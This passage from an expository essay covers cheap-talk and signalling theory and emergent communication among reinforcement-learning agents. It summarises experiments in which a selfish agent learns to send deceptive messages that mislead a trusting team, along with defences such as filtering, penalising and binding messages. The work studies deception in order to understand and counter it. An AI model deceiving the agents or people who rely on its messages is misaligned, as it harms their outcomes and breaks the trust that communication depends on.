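If the receiver starts to follow the symbols, the sender learns to lie. The receiver then learns to do the opposite of what the symbols indicate, and the sender goes back to telling the truth. With exact gradients and very small steps, x and y circle around zero forever, and larger steps widen the circle. In a game of the same form, Garrido-Merchán calculates that fifty steps of size 0.1 increase two learners' distance from the centre from 0.707 to 0.907. Neither agent gains anything over a full cycle, but at most moments in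 it the symbols predict the exit and the receiver responds to them, so a researcher who tested the pair at one of those moments would find both positive signalling and positive listening.

The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where the channel again goes unused. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. In a cooperative team, babbling means the agents have missed a better equilibrium. But in zero-sum games, as Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4*, every equilibrium is uninformative, so a receiver is right to ignore its rival's messages.

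### Partly shared interests

Talk can become worthless even when interests aren't opposed. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a company, Rayco, that wants to give Sally a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. Only Sally knows her ability, and Rayco thinks high and low are equally likely.

| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High ability | Sally 2, Rayco 1 | Sally 0, Rayco 0 |
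| Low ability | Sally 2, Rayco 0 | Sally 1, Rayco 3 |

Sally wants the demanding job whether her ability is high or low, so she would always claim high ability, and Rayco learns nothing from the claim. Rayco gives her the undemanding job and earns 1.5 on average, compared with 2 if it knew her ability. Sally also loses if her ability is high, since she gets 0 instead of 2. If the demanding job were worth 0 to her when her ability is low, she would have no reason to lie, and Rayco could learn her ability by asking.

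*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the cases between these extremes. In the standard example, a sender sees a number θ, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and sends a message to a receiver, which then picks a number y. The receiver loses (y − θ)² and the sender loses (y − θ − b)². The sender therefore wants the receiver to overshoot θ by b, and both agents know this.

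Exact reports cannot be an equilibrium, because if the receiver subtracts some amount c from every claim, the sender adds b + c. An equilibrium with vague reports is possible. With b = 0.1, suppose the sender says "low" when θ is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise. The receiver's best responses are the midpoints of the two ranges, 0.15 and 0.65. A sender that sees 0.2 wants the receiver to pick 0.3, but it still says "low", because exaggerating would make the receiver pick 0.65, which is further from 0.3 than 0.15 is. The boundary is at θ = 0.3 because the sender there wants 0.4, exactly halfway between the two responses.

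In general, the sender can report only which of N intervals contains θ, and each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. The intervals fit between 0 and 1 only if

2bN(N − 1) < 1

The table gives the largest N for several values of b and the receiver's average squared error in that equilibrium.

| b | Most intervals | Receiver's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
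| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (babbling) | 0.083 |

*Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the original proof that equilibria take this form, and the theorem still holds.

The formula does not include vocabulary size. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a wide channel between agents with partly conflicting rewards will not produce detailed messages, whatever the architecture. This holds at equilibrium, but agents in training may be far from equilibrium, and experiments have found them communicating both less and more than the theory allows.

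### Why a costly act can be believed

Suppose Sally can buy a certificate for 1.5, whatever her ability, and Rayco gives the demanding job only to certificate holders. If Sally has high ability, she gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 with the certificate and 0 without it. If she has low ability, she also gets 0.5 with it, but 1 without it. She therefore buys the certificate only if her ability is high, so Rayco can infer her ability from whether she has one.

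The price separates honest applicants from liars because a liar has less to gain from the certificate. At a price of 0.5 both would buy it, so it would not distinguish them. In the best-known version, Michael Spence's model of education, the signal works instead because studying is easier for able workers. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) gives a similar example from biology, in which a strong deer grows extra-large antlers to show that it can survive with them. Such signals are wasteful. Sally, who is able, ends up with 0.5, but she would have had 2 if Rayco could see her ability.

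Ordinary talk can also be more effective when senders can destroy some of their own payoff. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) studies this option, which can add equilibria to Crawford and Sobel's game. Another possibility is to make information verifiable. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a family of models in which agents can withhold information but cannot lie about it.

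A sender can also become believable by committing to a reporting rule in advance, but this may not benefit the receiver. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor, who wants convictions, commits to an investigation that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. Half of the defendants reported as guilty really are, so the judge convicts them all, and the conviction rate rises from zero to 60%. The judge interprets every report correctly but still decides only 70% of cases correctly, no more than if they acquitted everyone.

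### Negotiating with proposals and with symbols

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, put a binding channel and a free one in the same task. Two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent has its own private value, from 0 to 10, for each type of item. The agents take turns, and on each turn an agent produces three outputs:

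- a proposal, which states how many of each item it wants for itself
- a string of arbitrary symbols
- a decision whether to accept the partner's last proposal, which ends the game on those terms

If the agents run out of turns, both get nothing. The limit varies at random between 4 and 10 turns because, if it were fixed, agent A, which goes first, could wait until its last turn and make a lopsided offer that its partner would have to accept.

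Cao and colleagues showed each agent its partner's proposals, its partner's symbols, both or neither. Hidden proposals still determined the deal, so an agent that saw only symbols could not see what it was accepting, and its partner could promise one division and propose another.

Selfish agents learned from their own reward, and prosocial agents learned from the sum of both agents' rewards. The table shows the range of joint rewards in the middle half of games, as a share of the highest possible joint reward.

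| What the partner sees | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.62–0.97 | 0.93–1.00 |
| Symbols | 0.61–0.94 | 1.00–1.00 |
| Proposals | 0.81–0.95 | 0.89–1.00 |
| Both | 0.81–0.95 | 0.88–1.00 |

Selfish agents gained nothing from the symbols, averaging 0.75 with them and 0.77 with no channel. Their messages mostly repeated a single symbol, and one agent took all the items. With both symbols and proposals visible, they averaged 0.87. The agents bargained when they could see proposals. In one game, agent A first asked for four strawberries when there was only one. Four turns later, the agents agreed on terms worth 37 to A and 35 to B, out of a possible total of 77.

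Prosocial agents did best with symbols, averaging 0.99, compared with 0.95 without a channel. Cao and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the agents' private values from the messages. It got 81% of agent B's values right and 26% of agent A's, where chance was 20%. So B reported its values and A worked out the division. For selfish agents, the figures were 25% and 21%.

Proposals didn't help prosocial agents. These agents averaged 0.93 with proposals alone and 0.92 with both channels, slightly less than with no channel. Cao and colleagues suspect that because proposals have a meaning from the start, the agents settle into a local optimum before they learn to use the symbols.

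This is good evidence that selfish agents use a binding channel more readily than a free one, but it doesn't show why. Proposals differ from the symbols both in being binding and in having a fixed meaning. Because the symbols have no meaning at first, the selfish agents had a joint exploration problem on top of their conflict of interest. Giving them non-binding symbols with fixed meanings would separate the effect of binding from the effect of fixed meaning.

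Cao and colleagues also overstate Crawford and Sobel's theoretical result. They cite it as showing that agents should not be expected to communicate once their interests diverge by a finite amount, but the theorem allows coarse messages as long as the difference is small. Their conclusion that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge is stronger than either the theorem or the experiment supports.

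### Varying the amount of conflict

Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, tested that conclusion by varying how much the agents' interests conflict. In their game, the sender's target is a random point on a circle, and the receiver's target lies a fixed angle away from it. The sender transmits a message, the receiver picks a point, and each agent loses the angular distance between that point and its own target. At 0° the agents have the same target, while at 180° their losses always add up to 180°, so one agent's gain is the other's loss.

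If the receiver learns nothing from the messages, each agent ends up 90° from its target on average. Noukhovitch and colleagues used this as the baseline without communication and compared both agents' losses with it, because a message can influence a receiver without helping it, which they call manipulation. If the sender's loss falls below 90° while the receiver's rises above it, the messages are influencing the receiver, but it would do better to ignore them.

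Standard learning algorithms produced communication between agents with partly conflicting interests. The agents communicated less as the angle between their targets grew, and hardly at all from 120° onwards. This roughly fits the incentives. If the receiver knew its own target exactly, the sender's loss would equal that angle, so full disclosure benefits the sender only below 90°.

This result fits the equilibrium theory less well. Crawford and Sobel's intervals each have to be longer than the last, which is possible on a line but not on a circle, where the last interval is next to the first. So as long as the receiver has one fixed response to each message, no informative code is an equilibrium at any angle above zero. Instead, the receiver probably kept shifting its responses towards its own target while the sender kept changing symbols to compensate, and information passed in the meantime.

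Noukhovitch and colleagues returned to the negotiation game but could not reproduce Cao and colleagues' result for the symbol channel, so the figures for that channel are less certain. In Noukhovitch and colleagues' own version, agent A hid its proposals, and they argue that communication emerges only if both agents benefit from it. When they changed the rule for ending a negotiation, selfish agents did communicate. The earlier failure therefore reflects the rules of that game at least as much as it reflects how selfish agents behave in general. Some common interest seems to be enough for communication, provided the task rewards both agents for using the channel.

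### One selfish agent in a trusting team

A receiver that has learned to trust its partners is worse off against a rival than one that ignores messages. If the receiver in the two-exit problem always follows the symbols and a rival replaces the sender, the rival can make it miss every time. The receiver's reward then falls to 0, compared with ½ for guessing.

Blumenkamp and Prorok, in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, created this situation with simulated robots on a grid. In two of the three tasks, six agents earn reward for entering cells that no agent has visited, anywhere on the map in one task and only on its right-hand side in the other. In the third task, each of 16 agents earns reward for every step it spends at its own goal, and no two agents can occupy the same cell. Agents send continuous-valued messages to others within range.

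Blumenkamp and Prorok first trained a fully cooperative team. They then replaced one member with a selfish agent, which they trained to maximize only its own reward while the others stayed fixed. Its learning signal included the effect of its messages on the others' moves, but did not explicitly reward deception. Finally, they retrained the rest of the team with the selfish agent present. Each cell below gives the average reward per team member, followed by the selfish agent's reward.

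| Task | Cooperative team alone | Selfish agent cannot send | Selfish agent can send | After the team retrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole map | 67.1 | 58.6 / 45.5 | 45.6 / 103.7 | 60.8 / 32.9 |
| Right-hand side | 52.9 | 47.5 / 27.6 | 34.8 / 90.9 | 50.8 / 10.4 |
| Reaching goals | 29.1 | 28.0 / 17.8 | 8.9 / 37.7 | 27.1 / 5.6 |

The selfish agent's reward was 128%, 229% and 112% higher when it could send messages. A separate network, trained to reconstruct an agent's observations from its messages, worked much better on the team's messages than on the selfish agent's. The other agents' estimates of which cells were still free became wrong.

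In the two exploration tasks, the deception mostly moved reward from one agent to another. On the right-hand side, for example, the six agents earned about 265 in total whether or not the selfish agent could send messages. In the goal-reaching task, the deception reduced the total reward, because the selfish agent gained about 20 while the other fifteen lost about 287 between them.

Retraining restored most of the team's reward, though on the whole map it stayed about 6 points short of the original. The selfish agent then earned less than when it couldn't send messages. Blumenkamp and Prorok leave training both sides together to future work, so this doesn't show that a team can keep up with a liar that adapts too. They found no effect when they divided the map so that the agents weren't competing for the same cells.

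### Ignoring, filtering and pricing messages

A receiver can ignore a dedicated channel, unlike a robot standing in a doorway, and still move as well as before. In Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment, cooperative teams trained without messages earned 63.2, 38.9 and 22.4 per agent on the three tasks, more than the deceived teams earned on each. The comparison somewhat favors the teams without messages because they had no selfish member, but the gap in the third task (22.4 against 8.9) is large. Silencing everyone also removes the benefit of honest messages, which had raised the reward on the right-hand side in the second task from 38.9 to 52.9.

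Filtering messages by sender would be better, but it requires knowing who sent them. Cao and colleagues found that identifying agents can also help a selfish agent. They trained one with a community of nine selfish agents and one prosocial agent. When the selfish agent went first and could see proposals, it earned 81% of its maximum reward from the prosocial partner without name tags identifying the agents, and 96% with them.

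Receivers can also learn what to infer from a message. Farrell and Rabin observe that people start from a statement's usual meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. The listening loss trained a similar skill in the language models that played Among Us, because it rewarded crewmates for reaching the right conclusion whether or not the speakers were truthful.

Penalizing messages is less dependable. A fixed penalty per symbol is the same for true and false symbols, so it deters liars only when honest senders have more to gain than liars do, as with Sally's certificate. It can also stop a code from forming, as the penalties in the T-maze did.

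Penalizing only false messages targets lying more directly, if someone can check the messages afterwards. In the two-exit problem, a rival facing a trusting receiver gains 1 by lying, so any penalty above 1 makes lying worse than telling the truth. But if the rival can also stay silent, it will, because it gets ½ when the receiver guesses and nothing when the receiver is informed. Such penalties can extract information only from senders that gain from being believed.

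The remaining option is to make messages binding, so that announcing a division of the items, for example, makes an offer the partner can accept. Selfish agents could bargain over such a channel. But a binding message affects the rewards, which makes it an environment action, so agents can no longer try out symbols without consequences.
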